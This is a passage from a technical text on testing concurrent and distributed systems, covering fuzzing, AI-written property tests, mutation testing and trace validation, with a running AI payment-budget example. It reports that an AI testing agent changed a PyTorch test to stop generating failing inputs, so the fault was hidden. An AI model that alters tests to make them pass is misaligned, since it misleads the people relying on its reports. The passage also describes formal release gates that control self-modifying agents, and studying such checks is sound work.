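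These checks, together with Loom and Shuttle, stopped 16 issues from reaching production. Five were ordinary errors, five involved crashes and six involved concurrency. One of the crash bugs required an unlikely combination of events. A piece of data had to be just long enough to spill onto a second page of the disk, a crash had to lose only that page, and the lost bytes of a random label had to match the marker that begins every piece of data. ShardStore would then misread the damaged piece and skip the valid one after it, making the valid one inaccessible. The developer found the bug by running the tests before submitting the code for review.

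Loom found a bug that resembles the case of the two controllers sharing a budget. One thread had written new index data to disk but had not yet recorded its location when a cleanup thread checked the records, found no reference to the data, and discarded it. The first thread then recorded a location that no longer held anything.

Two of the 16 issues were faults in the reference models. Shrinking helped to explain one of them. The first failing sequence had 61 operations, including 9 crashes and 14 writes totalling 226 kilobytes. The tool reduced it to 6 operations, including one crash and two writes totalling 2 bytes. Shrinking works only if the same commands fail again on the next run, so the team had to remove hidden sources of randomness. Rust's standard lookup table, for example, goes through its contents in a different order each time.

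Biasing the random inputs gave mixed results. Making reads favour keys that an earlier command had stored helped, because two random keys almost never match. Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning* explains that no inconsistency could arise if every command touched a different object. Favouring data sizes close to the size of a disk page also helped, but copying the mix of sizes and operations from real customer traffic had no effect on what the tests found. The team came to rely on plain randomness unless measurements showed that a bias helped.

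Two specialists worked on the checks full-time for nine months and a third for three, a total of 21 person-months. The reference models and checks came to about 8,900 lines, a fifth the size of ShardStore. Bornholt and colleagues compare this with proofs of other storage systems, which needed three to ten times as much code as the systems they covered. Engineers with no background in formal methods later extended the tests and were the last to edit 18% of the lines. AWS's *How automated reasoning helps Amazon S3 innovate at scale* says the tests try hundreds of millions of scenarios before any change reaches production.

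Despite their large number, the tests missed a bug after a developer added a cache, which keeps recently used data in memory. Every test used such a large cache that the data was nearly always in it, so the tests hardly ever ran the code for fetching missing data. A colleague found the bug by reading that code. Once the team made the cache smaller, the tests found it too. The earlier check of ten requests against a budget of 10 had the same weakness, because the limit was too large for the test to exceed.

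The team also did not test crashes and concurrency together, because it had found no effective automated way to do so. A budget controller would need that combined testing if it ran as two copies, each of which could crash between reserving a unit and sending a request.

### Fuzzing and fault injection

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of random or mutated inputs. Many fuzzers report only crashes, but Brooker and Desai describe one at Amazon that could also catch wrong answers. When engineers changed the Aurora database to spread its data over many machines, they generated random tables, data and queries and ran them on the new version. They then compared the answers with those from the older version, which keeps everything together and served as the oracle.

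Fault injection deliberately causes errors, pauses and machine failures in a test system or a live one. Amazon ran 733 such experiments on its shopping site before its 2024 Prime Day sale. Brooker and Desai justify the effort by citing a 2014 study of distributed systems by Yuan and colleagues, in which 92% of catastrophic failures came from mishandling non-fatal errors. The unsafe protocol's refund after a timeout is a mistake of this kind.

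Watching for error messages during these experiments would miss that overspend, because every payment succeeds. Brooker and Desai recommend comparing the system's behavior with a formal specification instead, which they say catches many more bugs than looking at logs and metrics.

### Searching for the worst case

Adversarial testing, which doesn't require a human attacker, chooses inputs and schedules that seem likely to break the invariant. In the simplest version, a fuzzer records which parts of the program have run (code coverage), keeps any input that reaches new code, and changes that input further. This is good at getting past checks that reject most random inputs, but it helps less with the order of events. For example, the designer's three original scenarios already use every rule of the unsafe protocol, including the refund, and none of them overspends.

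Optimisation needs a score that rises as a run gets closer to a violation. The number of landed payments is a poor score for the budget example because it stays at zero until step 5 of the seven-step run. A better score also counts the requests that can still land, as in the proof. It reaches 3 at step 4, before any money has moved, so a search that keeps and extends its highest-scoring runs would select this run early.

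*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to Baidu Apollo, an open-source self-driving system. The tool starts with a driving situation, such as a turn at a junction, and changes the positions and movements of other vehicles. It runs each version in a simulator, scores the result and builds on the versions with the best scores. Its oracles detect collisions, cars that stop moving and failed trips. In 20,635 tests, the tool found 520 hazardous behaviors, which the team traced to 15 root causes. That 2.5% is not an accident rate, because the tool deliberately searched for hazards. After the team patched four of the causes, those problems disappeared.

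An AI model can also direct the search. *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) presents an agent that reads a program, observes which threads use the same data, and proposes how they might interfere. It turns each idea into a few constraints, such as "this write must come after that read", for a scheduler to enforce. If the program runs in the planned order without failing, the agent revises the plan or drops the idea. REINS reports a bug only after a real run has failed.

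One of the bugs it found was in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. A flag records whether any blocks of a certain kind of code exist. One thread removes the last block, but before it clears the flag, another thread adds a new block and sets the flag. The first thread then clears the flag even though the new block exists. A later memory access skips a safety check because the flag is cleared, and the program crashes. The agent's first plan put the two updates in the wrong order, but the program repaired the flag before anything read it. The second plan made a memory access happen before the repair, and the program crashed.

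REINS found six previously unknown bugs in two Mozilla projects, and developers confirmed and fixed three of them. In 52 small programs with one known bug each, it found 48 of the bugs, while the two best conventional tools found 47 and 46. REINS needed at most about 100 controlled runs to find each one, whereas the other tools sometimes needed thousands. But it took a median of seven minutes per bug, hundreds of times longer than the others, because the agent spends most of its time reasoning.

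REINS currently looks only for crashes, failed assertions and programs that hang. An overspend is none of these, so to use REINS on the budget controller, a designer would first have to add an assertion that stops the program at the third payment.

### Properties written by AI agents

People use property-based testing less than they might because good properties are hard to think of. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe et al., 2025) gives this job to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent reads a Python module and its documentation, writes properties and tests, runs them, and decides whether each failure is a real bug. If it thinks the test was wrong, it revises the test.

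Across 100 software packages, the agent wrote 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. The team reviewed 50 of them, drawn from the 80% that the model had rated highest, and judged 56% valid and 32% worth reporting to the developers. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score on a stricter rating, 18 were valid. One valid bug was in NumPy, a widely used mathematics library. A function that should produce only positive random numbers sometimes returned negative ones because of rounding errors, and the developers accepted a fix.

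Even experts found these judgements difficult, and the two reviewers often disagreed before discussing their answers. A failing test may also reflect a misunderstanding about what the program should do. For example, the agent reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The developers replied that this was intentional, because the function can use an older calendar.

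Naziri and colleagues tried the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on compilers, databases and other programs that are harder to test. In a sample of 30 raw test failures, 21 (70%) were false alarms, compared with 26 of 30 for a simpler tool that never runs its own tests. The team reported 180 bugs found with the agent. Developers had confirmed 109 and rejected 3, and 68 were still waiting for an answer. Few were rejected because the team filtered the failures first. An AI agent removed likely false alarms, and the researchers then read and reproduced every bug before reporting it. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new, and other people had independently reported the remaining 44.

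Only 24 of the 180 were crashes or similar failures. The rest were wrong results, which a test can detect only if it contains the right property. In one case, a program that lists when scheduled jobs will run gave a Monday for a job that should run only on Sundays, Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays. The agent had written its own 92-line version of the scheduling rules to compare the program against. A conventional fuzzer called MetaMut found more compiler crashes, 23 to the agent's 4, and the two sets had none in common.

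An agent that writes and revises its own tests can also hide a fault it has found. When testing one function in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, the agent reported a failure but then changed the test to stop generating the inputs that caused the failure. The final test passes, so anyone who kept only that version would miss the fault.

Safety rules carry a similar risk. Maaz and colleagues instructed their agent to test only claims made in the code or its documentation. If the unsafe controller is documented as returning the unit to the budget after a timeout, the agent may well test for that behavior, and the unsafe protocol will pass. The limit on payments has to come from someone who knows what the budget is for. Given that invariant, an agent can be very useful for writing the generator and the simulated payment service.

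### When the search finds nothing

A clean result is stronger evidence the more likely the search was to find a fault if there was one. For probabilistic concurrency testing, we can calculate a minimum for that chance. For example, 900 runs of a program with three threads and 100 steps have at least about a 95% chance of detecting a bug of depth 2, provided that the test's inputs can trigger it. For a bug of depth 3, the guaranteed chance is only about 3%.

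Coverage-guided fuzzers, optimisers and AI agents usually come with no such guarantee. The rule of three doesn't apply to them either, because it assumes independent runs and each of their runs depends on the results of earlier ones. The best available evidence of how well they search comes from trying them on known faults, which mutation testing does systematically.

Zhang and colleagues gave six search methods five hours on each of 75 programs. Other researchers had inserted 20 concurrency bugs into each program. REINS found 769 of the 1,500 bugs, and the best conventional tool found 731. Simple random scheduling found 439, and two versions of probabilistic concurrency testing found 413 and 489. Even REINS missed nearly half of the bugs. One reason is that all the methods used a single input for each program, and some of the bugs need a different input to appear. Three of the methods were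 also still finding bugs when the time ran out.

A clean result also depends on which commands the generator has. The safe budget protocol passes every run of the uniform search, and no number of extra runs will change that. Duplicated requests can cause the protocol to overspend, but the search cannot expose this unless the tester adds a command that copies a request in transit.

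## Mutation testing: whether the checks would notice a fault

The safe budget protocol passes the designer's three scenarios, but almost any protocol would pass a weak enough set of scenarios. Mutation testing measures how weak the checks are by running them on mutants, which are copies of the program with one deliberate fault each. The tester counts how many mutants fail at least one check. If a mutant passes every check, the same fault could be in the real program and these checks would miss it.

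Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues (2023), in *Property-Based Mutation Testing*, give the usual formula:

mutation score = detected mutants / (valid mutants − equivalent mutants)

A mutant is valid if it compiles. It is equivalent if it gives the same output as the original for every possible input, in which case no test can detect it.

### Four mutants of the safe protocol

Testers usually make mutants with mutation operators, which are rules such as "delete a statement" or "replace one comparison with another". Small changes of this kind turn the safe budget controller into four mutants:

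- **Refund.** A timeout returns the unit to the budget, as in the unsafe protocol.
- **No check.** The controller sends a request even if no unit is available.
- **No reservation.** Sending a request does not reduce the number of available units.
- **Changed comparison.** The controller sends a request if available ≠ 0, instead of if available > 0.

The table gives the number of payments in each scenario, assuming every sent request lands unless the scenario prevents it. The last column shows a new scenario, in which request 1 times out and lands after the controller has handled requests 2 and 3.

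| Version | Two requests | Three requests, no timeout | Request 1 times out, never lands | Request 1 times out, lands late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe protocol | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Refund | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| No check | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| No reservation | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Changed comparison | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The invariant allows two payments, so the original three scenarios detect the no-check and no-reservation mutants but miss the refund mutant. The mutant with the changed comparison is equivalent to the original program and isn't counted, so the score is 2/3. Adding the late-landing scenario raises the score to 3/3, and that scenario detects all three mutants by itself.

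The surviving refund mutant is more useful to the designer than the mutation score because it shows that no scenario lets a timed-out request take effect after the controller has spent that request's unit again.

### Equivalent mutants

The changed comparison is equivalent because the number of available units never falls below zero, as the proof of the safe protocol established. For numbers that aren't negative, "greater than zero" and "not equal to zero" mean the same thing. Counting this mutant as a failure would cap the score at 3/4 however good the tests were. Bartocci and colleagues found 30 equivalent mutants in their experiments, all with a similar cause. Each one replaced a signal that could never be negative with its absolute value.

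Whether a mutant is equivalent to the original can depend on an assumption about timing. This one is equivalent only if the controller checks for a unit and takes it in a single step. In the earlier race, two copies of the controller both take the last unit, which leaves the shared count at −1. After that, the controller refuses all further requests with the original comparison but allows them all with the changed one.

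No algorithm can find every equivalent mutant. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) connects this limit to test generation. If a tool could produce tests that detect every non-equivalent mutant of any program, we could decide whether a mutant is equivalent by running it and the original on those tests and comparing the results. Since no algorithm can decide equivalence for programs in general, no such tool can exist.

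Testers are therefore often left with mutants they can't classify, and these can make a large difference to the mutation score. *KernelMutate* (2026) mutates automatically generated programs for graphics processors. Its baseline test detected 539 of the 616 mutants that at least one test had shown to be faulty. Another 450 mutants remained unresolved. The baseline's score is 87.5% if all of those are equivalent, but about 51% if none are.

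Mutants that won't run cause the same kind of uncertainty. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) began with 39 cases, of which 24 could be evaluated. One was equivalent, and the existing checks detected 2 of the other 23, a score of 8.7%. Including the equivalent mutant would have lowered the score only to 8.3%, but if the 15 cases that could not be evaluated were all faults the checks would have caught, the score would be 45%. Readers need all of these counts to interpret the score.

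Practical obstacles to mutation testing also include computing costs and the difficulty of fitting it into developers' work, according to *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026). Equivalent mutants are not the main reason companies avoid the method.

### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

A mutation score matters only if tests that detect mutants also tend to detect real faults. The usual argument that they do has two parts. The competent programmer hypothesis, as Budd and colleagues state it, is that a program is either correct or close to a correct program. The coupling effect, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) named in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, is that tests good enough to find simple errors often also find much more complex ones.

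Budd and colleagues prove a version of the coupling effect for decision tables, which specify what to do for each combination of yes-or-no conditions. A mutant changes one "don't care" entry to "yes" or "no". Under certain assumptions, tests that detect all non-equivalent mutants also rule out every other non-equivalent table with the same conditions and actions, however different it is. For 20 conditions and 10 rules, at most 400 tests are needed, out of over a million possible inputs. One assumption is that no two rules have the same actions. Without it, the result can fail, and the paper gives two tables that behave differently but agree on a set of tests that detects every mutant of one of them.

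No such theorem covers ordinary programs, so the evidence has to come from experiments. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposes it. If mutants are a good substitute for real faults, adding that test should also increase the number of mutants detected.

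It did so for 73% of the faults. The team examined the remaining 95 by hand. A stronger version of an existing operator would have helped with 25 of them, including one where the program searched a name for its first dot instead of its last. A new operator would have helped with 7, and the team found no suitable operator for the other 63.

The 73% figure partly reflects tests that ran previously untested code, which tends to expose many mutants at once. When the added test ran no new code, it detected more mutants only 59% of the time, and usually three or fewer. So a test suite can start catching a real fault while its mutation score hardly changes. Even so, Just and colleagues found that the mutation score was a better guide to real fault detection than the share of statements the tests ran.

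Later studies have had mixed results. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* applies a stricter measure that considers how many tests fail and why. Of 144 real faults, 51% had at least one strongly coupled mutant, but only about 10% of the 32,002 mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault. According to *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), Patterson and colleagues studied methods for deciding which tests to run first and concluded that mutants may not be an effective substitute for real faults.

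A score of 90% thus does not mean that the tests would find 90% of real faults. The five Java programs were tools and libraries for tasks such as drawing charts and handling dates, so the results may not apply to protocols whose faults depend on the order of events. There is even less evidence for mutants of trained neural networks. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) says it remains unclear whether these mutants resemble real faults.

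### Broken formal models and broken oracles

Mutation testing also works on formal models, where it can show that the scope is too small. When the budget is two and there are only two requests, a model checker finds no violation in the safe protocol or in the refund, no-check and no-reservation mutants. The mutation score is therefore 0/3, even though the checker has tried every order of events. With three requests, it finds all three faults. The shortest counterexample has seven steps for the refund mutant and six for each of the others.

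The pass for two requests is vacuous because two units are enough for both. The controller never has to refuse a request, so removing the rule that makes it refuse has no effect.

A larger scope doesn't always expose a harmful mutant. If the formal model leaves out late landings, the refund mutant passes with any number of requests. When a harmful mutant survives an exhaustive check, the designer should check whether the scope is too small, the formal model is missing an event, or the invariant is too weak.

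The oracle can also be at fault. An oracle that checks only whether the number of available units is negative detects the no-check mutant but not the other two, so its score stays at 1/3 however many runs the tester adds. If the oracle instead checks the condition from the proof, that available + sent + landed = 2 and available is never negative, the original three scenarios detect all three mutants. The designer can therefore improve the oracle instead of adding a scenario. The refund mutant fails as soon as request 1 times out, if the oracle still counts that request as able to land.

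In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) makes such tests a condition of releasing Antahkarana, software that runs AI agents that can change their own policies. An agent can act only with a single-use token, which the software issues after approving that action. Soni checked three invariants in a formal model with 291 reachable states, then deliberately broke each one. The checker found an action without a token in 4 steps, an action after a supervisor had stopped the agent in 8, and a reused token in 5.

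Soni's automated tests include these broken models, so a later change that made the checker approve everything would block the release. Further invariants for memory, tool use and other features came with their own broken models, bringing the total to 40, and the checks rejected all of them. This is good evidence that the checks can fail, but weaker evidence that they would catch a subtle mistake, because Soni designed each fault to break a particular rule. The core's three broken models also test only three of its six invariants. The two faults that Sérié planted in OxyMake's formal models and the mutants of Zhu and Wang serve a similar purpose.

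*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to the oracle, or checker, in its tests of AI agents. These tests use tasks where information changes partway through, such as a clinic session that moves to another location while the agent is booking it. The team altered the stored results of a run to see whether the checker would reject the corrupted ones and accept the valid ones. Without the valid cases, a checker that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

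The team wrote down the expected results for ten held-out cases and sealed them before the run. The checker met eight of the ten expectations, and neither miss was an error in the checker:

- In one corrupted case, someone had replaced the clinic in the booking. The checker rejected it for the expected reason and also, correctly, because the agent's report no longer matched the booking. The written expectation had left out this second reason.
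- One valid case never ran, because the test software could not handle the curly braces in its data. The team counted this as a miss and did not repair and rerun it.

The checker rejected all five corrupted cases and accepted the four valid cases that ran. But the test was not blind, because the held-out file had been read before the run.

Harder tests gave worse results. GPT-6, which had access to the code, prepared 10 valid records of agent runs and 18 corrupted ones. The part of EnvOS that replays stored evaluations accepted all 28, because it reused old conclusions about whether a run was valid instead of working them out again. A test with only the valid records would have missed this fault. Another part, which works out validity from the raw logs, rejected 14 of the 18 corrupted records.

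Kadu and colleagues also used faults from AI models that had not seen the code. A GPT-6 chat that saw only excerpts from the rules and the record format designed 26 corruptions. The full pipeline caught 24 of these and accepted none as clean. A Gemini agent, which also received sample records and wrote its own generator, produced 39. The pipeline caught 25 of these and accepted 12 as clean, and it wrongly rejected 3 of 16 valid records. The team disputes 19 of the Gemini agent's expected verdicts, so the true error rate is uncertain. But the contrast with the held-out set is a good reason to have someone other than the checker's developers choose the faults.

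### Counting only violations of the safety property

Many mutation tests count a mutant as detected if its output differs at all from the original's. By that standard, the designer's original three scenarios would score 3/3, even though the designer would never have seen an overspend. When request 1 times out and never lands, the refund mutant makes two payments and the safe protocol makes one. Their outputs differ, but two payments are still within the budget.

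Bartocci and colleagues avoid this problem with property-based mutation testing. They count a mutant as detected only if some test satisfies the safety property on the original and violates it on the mutant. They also exclude mutants that can never violate the property, even if their outputs differ from the original's. The budget scenarios still score 2/3 by this measure.

The experiments used two control systems built in Simulink, a tool for designing systems as block diagrams. One was an automatic transmission that must keep a car at or below 120 mph and its engine at or below 4,500 revolutions per minute. The other controlled an aircraft's elevators, the surfaces that tilt its nose up or down. One set of tests used widely spread random inputs, and the other searched for violations of the property.

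| System and tests | Mutants able to violate the property | Detected by any difference in output | Detected by a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission, random | 47 | 47 (100%) | 25 (53%) |
| Transmission, targeted | 47 | 46 (98%) | 27 (57%) |
| Elevators, random | 83 | 74 (89%) | 39 (47%) |
| Elevators, targeted | 83 | 70 (84%) | 35 (42%) |

The ordinary scores make the tests look thorough, but on the property that matters, the tests miss about half of the faults. Better tests were possible, since a search that was given the location of each fault found a violation for every mutant in the table, and 4 tests for the transmission and 12 for the elevators were enough to cover them all. Testers don't know where real faults are, so this search is useful for measuring tests but can't replace them.

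Neither set of tests produced a violation in any of the ten mutants that replaced one comparison with another. The faults were tiny changes, and their effects rarely grew large enough to break the property. This study covers only two systems, so the gap may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

*Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) proposes putting faults into the messages between a system's components. For example, a mutant could hide an obstacle from a car's planning software for one second. A hazard analysis would determine which faults to use. Shin calls a mutant weakly killed if it changes the car's control signals without affecting safety, and strongly killed if it leads to a safety violation that the original system avoids.

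The same approach suits the budget example, because a tester can drop, delay or duplicate messages between its components. Duplicated requests can make even the safe protocol overspend, which none of the four mutants of the controller's code would have revealed.

But Shin's rule for judging a test suite seems too strict. If a fault changes the control signals, the suite should contain a scenario in which that fault causes a safety violation. Suppose a fault makes a payment request disappear on its way from the AI model to the controller. This changes what the controller does but can't cause an overspend, so no test suite could satisfy the rule. Bartocci and colleagues' definition would exclude this mutant. Shin presents no experiments and leaves open whether the coupling effect holds for driving systems. The simulators are another difficulty, because two runs of the same scenario can differ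 even without a fault.

### Mutants written by AI models

Mutation operators can produce far more mutants than developers have time to read. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) describes Google's system, which shows developers at most one mutant per line of code. Developers in the study wrote stronger tests in response to the mutants or in anticipation of them.

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes ACH, a tool that uses language models to generate mutants relevant to an engineer's concern and tests to detect them. The paper is the first to report using this combination on large industrial systems. An engineer worried about overspending could ask for faults that let an agent pay too often, instead of reading hundreds of mutants with changed comparisons.

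*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) found that the language model writes subtler mutants if it can see the existing tests. Each mutant is much cheaper to produce with conventional tools, but people must review many useless ones, and each useful, verified fault cost less with the language model. However, the model could exploit only weaknesses apparent in the tests it saw.

*Test vs Mutant* (2026) describes AdverTest, a system in which one AI agent writes tests to catch the current mutants, another writes new mutants to get past the tests, and the two keep taking turns. AdverTest found more real defects than conventional search-based tools and earlier methods based on language models. This result is more informative than a high mutation score alone, which might only mean that one agent had learned to catch the kinds of fault the other tends to write.

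AI-written tests can also enforce faulty behaviour. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports tests that pass on a mutant but fail on the correct program. For example, a test that required a refund after every timeout would pass on the unsafe protocol and fail once someone fixed it. Testers should therefore run new tests on a version they trust as well as on the mutants.

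Mutation testing can also assess evaluations of a whole AI agent. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) makes small, realistic changes to an agent's configuration, such as renaming one of its tools, and checks whether the agent passes fewer tasks. A change counts as detected if the pass rate falls by at least ten percentage points, which is 5 of 50 hand-written tasks or 9 of 90 generated ones.

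A fault that affects only 4 of the 50 tasks can lower the pass rate by at most 8 points, which is too little for the evaluation to detect. Requiring a larger drop makes sense for general performance, because agents' results vary from run to run, but a single confirmed violation of a safety invariant should count.

### Faults that a full score misses

A score of 3/3 covers only the three faults behind it. Suppose a programmer makes the controller refund timed-out requests only when no units are left. All four budget scenarios miss this fault because any timeout in them happens while one unit is still available. If the controller sends requests 1 and 2 before request 1 times out, it gets a unit back, sends request 3 and can overspend. This fault differs from the refund mutant by a single condition, but the scenarios that detect the refund mutant miss it. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated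 Tests for Regression Testing* warns that standard operators may produce too many simple arithmetic and logical faults and too few faults in algorithms and data structures.

Timing faults need their own mutation operators, such as one that splits "check for a unit and take it" into two separate steps, because changing a comparison never does this. To catch that mutant, the tests must run two copies of the controller, and the scheduler must let both copies check before either takes the unit. If the tests run only one copy, the mutant survives however many times they run.

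Even in the right scenario, a test can detect a fault only by chance. In *Mutation Testing with Hyperproperties*, Fellner, Tabaei Befrouei and Weissenbacher (2019) distinguish tests that definitely detect a mutant, whatever choices the system makes, from tests that only potentially detect it. Their example is a drinks machine whose water tank should gain two units at each refill. A test can detect a mutant that always adds one unit by ordering drinks until the machine runs out too early. The same test may miss a mutant that adds either one or two units at random.

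On a real network, a test of the refund mutant is in this position, because the tester can't guarantee that request 1 will arrive late. A simulator that controls delivery can make it arrive late and so detect the mutant every time. In the earlier random simulation, each request has a 1-in-1,000 chance of timing out, and a timeout of either request 1 or request 2 causes an overspend. A batch of 1,000 runs includes 2,000 of these requests, so it has about an 86.5% chance of detecting the mutant. The tester might get a score of 3/3 from one batch and 2/3 from the next without changing anything. Reporting how often each mutant fails, and the seeds used for the runs, would make such a score easier to interpret.

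Mutation testing also assumes that the invariant is correct. Suppose the operator permits two payments, but the designer misreads the instruction and sets the limit to three in both the controller and the invariant. With four requests, a model checker still detects the refund, no-check and no-reservation mutants, because each can make four payments. The mutation score is 3/3, but the controller can make one more payment than the operator permitted.

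## Conformance checking: whether the code behaves as its formal model does

Model checking and proof established that the safe budget protocol never overspends, but that result applies to the running controller only if its code conforms to the formal model, meaning that the code behaves only as the model allows. The strongest way to establish conformance is to prove that every step of the code either corresponds to a step the model allows or changes nothing the model records, but most teams check only some steps.

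### Refinement

Code refines a formal model if every run of the code is also a run of the formal model, once we ignore details that the formal model leaves out. To make this precise, the designer defines a mapping that turns each state of the code into a state of the formal model, and then proves two things:

- Every starting state of the code maps to a permitted starting state of the formal model.
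- Whenever the code goes from a reachable state s to a state t, either the formal model allows a step from map(s) to map(t), or map(s) and map(t) are the same state.

If the mapped state stays the same, the formal model is said to stutter. Together, the two conditions mean that each reachable state of the code maps to a reachable state of the formal model, so an invariant of the formal model also holds for the code. The mapping must still count everything the invariant is meant to cover. If it leaves out payments made with a second company card, the invariant doesn't apply to them.

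Real code reserves a unit and sends the request in two steps, not one. If it writes the reservation to its database first, this mapping works:

| Step of the code | Step of the formal model |
|---|---|
| Write the reservation to the database | Send |
| Put the message on the network | None |
| Crash and restart | None |
| The payment service pays | Land |
| Stop waiting for a reply | Time out |

A crash between the first two steps leaves a request that counts as sent but never lands, which the formal model allows.

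If the code puts the message on the network before updating the database, the network step has to count as the send, because the request can arrive any time after it. If a crash then prevents the database update, the controller has two units on record while the formal model has one. The refinement proof fails when the controller uses the extra unit, because no allowed step in the model corresponds to that send.

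A full proof has to deal with every step of the code in this way. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) calls this daunting for a distributed program, partly because ordinary programming languages give little control over which operations are indivisible. The team behind Agenra, the system that decides whether an agent may make a tool call, avoided part of the problem by proving facts about the same functions that the system runs. Teams with a large existing codebase usually rely on weaker checks.

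### Replaying recorded runs

In trace validation, programmers add logging statements where the code completes a step of the formal model. They run the system, merge the logs from all its machines in order, and have a model checker look for a run of the formal model that matches the merged log line by line. If no run matches the whole log, someone has to find out whether the code, the formal model or the logging is wrong.

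Suppose a programmer has left the unsafe protocol's refund in the budget controller's code, and its log is "send 1, time out 1, send 2, send 3". Under the safe protocol, no unit is left for "send 3", so the search gets stuck at that line, although no money has moved yet. The designer's third scenario, in which request 1 times out and never lands, produces these lines. Its simulation passed because only two payments landed, but its log fails the conformance check. The other two scenarios contain no timeout, so their logs would pass.

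Cirstea and colleagues tried trace validation on several distributed programs and found disagreements between the code and the formal model in all of them. One concerned two-phase commit, where a manager may commit a transaction only after every participant has reported that it is ready. A programmer might count the reports without recording who sent them. If a participant then resends its report after a timeout, the manager counts it twice and may commit too early. Trace validation reliably caught this error. For another program, the formal model was too strict because it did not let a machine send a message to itself.

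Programmers often leave information out of the log because a value is too large or encrypted. The model checker then has to fill it in, and one log can match several states of the formal model. Suppose the budget log records that the controller sent a request, but not which one. After two such lines, the controller may have sent requests 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3, and the checker has to consider all three. If the next line reads "land 3", the checker can rule out the first possibility. The log passes if at least one possibility remains at the end.

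This lets a faulty run pass. Suppose the unsafe controller sends all three requests, but its log records only that requests 2 and 3 landed. That log matches a run of the safe protocol in which the controller never sent request 1, so the checker accepts it. If the log also recorded that request 1 timed out, the check would fail, because a request can time out only after the controller sends it, and the safe protocol never sends three requests with a budget of two.

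Missing information also slows the search. For a 90-event log from the commit protocol with 16 participants, Cirstea and colleagues report that TLC explored 91 states when the log contained every variable and event. When the log contained only event names, a breadth-first search did not finish within an hour. A depth-first search, which follows one possibility as far as it can before trying the next, finished after about 557,000 states. Depth-first search suits this task because a single match is enough.

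Trace validation covers only recorded runs. It also can't detect a formal model that allows too much. If the formal model lets the controller send requests at any time, every log from the unsafe code will pass. Model checking the same formal model would reveal the overspend, so the two checks are best used together.

### Microsoft and MongoDB

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework runs cloud services without requiring customers to trust the operators of the machines. The machines keep copies of a shared log and elect a leader to add entries to it. In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) describe how they connected a TLA+ model of this protocol to the existing C++ code.

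Adding 15 logging statements and improving the test software took about a day. Getting most of the logs to match the formal model took about two engineer-months, much of it spent extending TLC and working out which was wrong whenever they differed. Connecting a second formal model, which describes what the service's clients can observe, took only about one engineer-week.

The project as a whole found six serious bugs in the protocol before they affected users. Five threatened safety, and the sixth could stop the system from making progress. Model checking, rather than trace validation, found one of the six after 48 hours on a 128-core machine.

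Another bug shows how the methods can work together. The leader records how much of the log each follower has copied. In the formal model, this number stayed the same when a follower rejected a message, but trace validation showed that the code could lower it. Nobody yet knew whether the difference was harmful. The team changed one line of the formal model to match the code, and a random search then found a 34-state run that broke a main safety property. A 150-line test based on that run confirmed that the code could treat entries as committed when it shouldn't.

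The existing tests already triggered another bug, in which a follower could delete committed entries, but their checks were too weak to detect it. The log from one of these tests failed trace validation. The team now runs trace validation automatically as the code changes.

MongoDB's attempt at trace validation on its main database server went much worse. Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer (2020) report in *eXtreme Modelling in Practice* that two engineers gave up after ten weeks. The engineers had applied it to five handwritten tests and one randomized test, and only one handwritten test produced logs that passed.

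Part of the difficulty was getting a consistent log. Each log entry had to include the server's list of database operations. To read that list, the logging code needed several locks, which threads use to keep one another from changing shared data. Taking the locks in the wrong order could halt the server, and releasing one early could let other machines react to a change before it was in the log. Solving this took about a month.

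The formal model was also too simple. The engineers had written it to explain and check the design, so it assumed, for example, that there was never more than one leader, although in reality two can briefly coexist. They added or changed 252 of its 345 lines, which increased the number of states from 42,034 to 371,368 and the time for a model check from 2 seconds to 14 minutes. Where changing the formal model seemed impractical, they avoided certain tests or edited the logs to match the model, and they worried that such edits could hide real bugs.

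Howard and colleagues attribute some of MongoDB's trouble to the engineers not using certain features of TLA+, such as letting the checker infer missing values and combining several small steps into one, though TLC did not support combining steps until later. Davis and colleagues conclude instead that anyone who plans to validate traces should write the formal model with the code's structure in mind. They expected each further formal model to take nearly as much work as the first, but at Microsoft the second took far less.

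These projects used logs from tests. PObserve, which Amazon's P team built in 2023, can also use logs from production. According to Brooker and Desai, it compares the logs with the behavior that a system's P description allows. Production logs record delays and failures that no tester arranged. PObserve checks them only after the event, so in the budget example it could report an overspend but not prevent it. Brooker and Desai give no figures for the bugs it has found or the effort it takes.

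### Giving the code and the formal model the same inputs

A tester can also give the code and the formal model the same commands and compare their states after each one. This is called differential testing. Amazon used it for Cedar and ShardStore, with another program as the reference.

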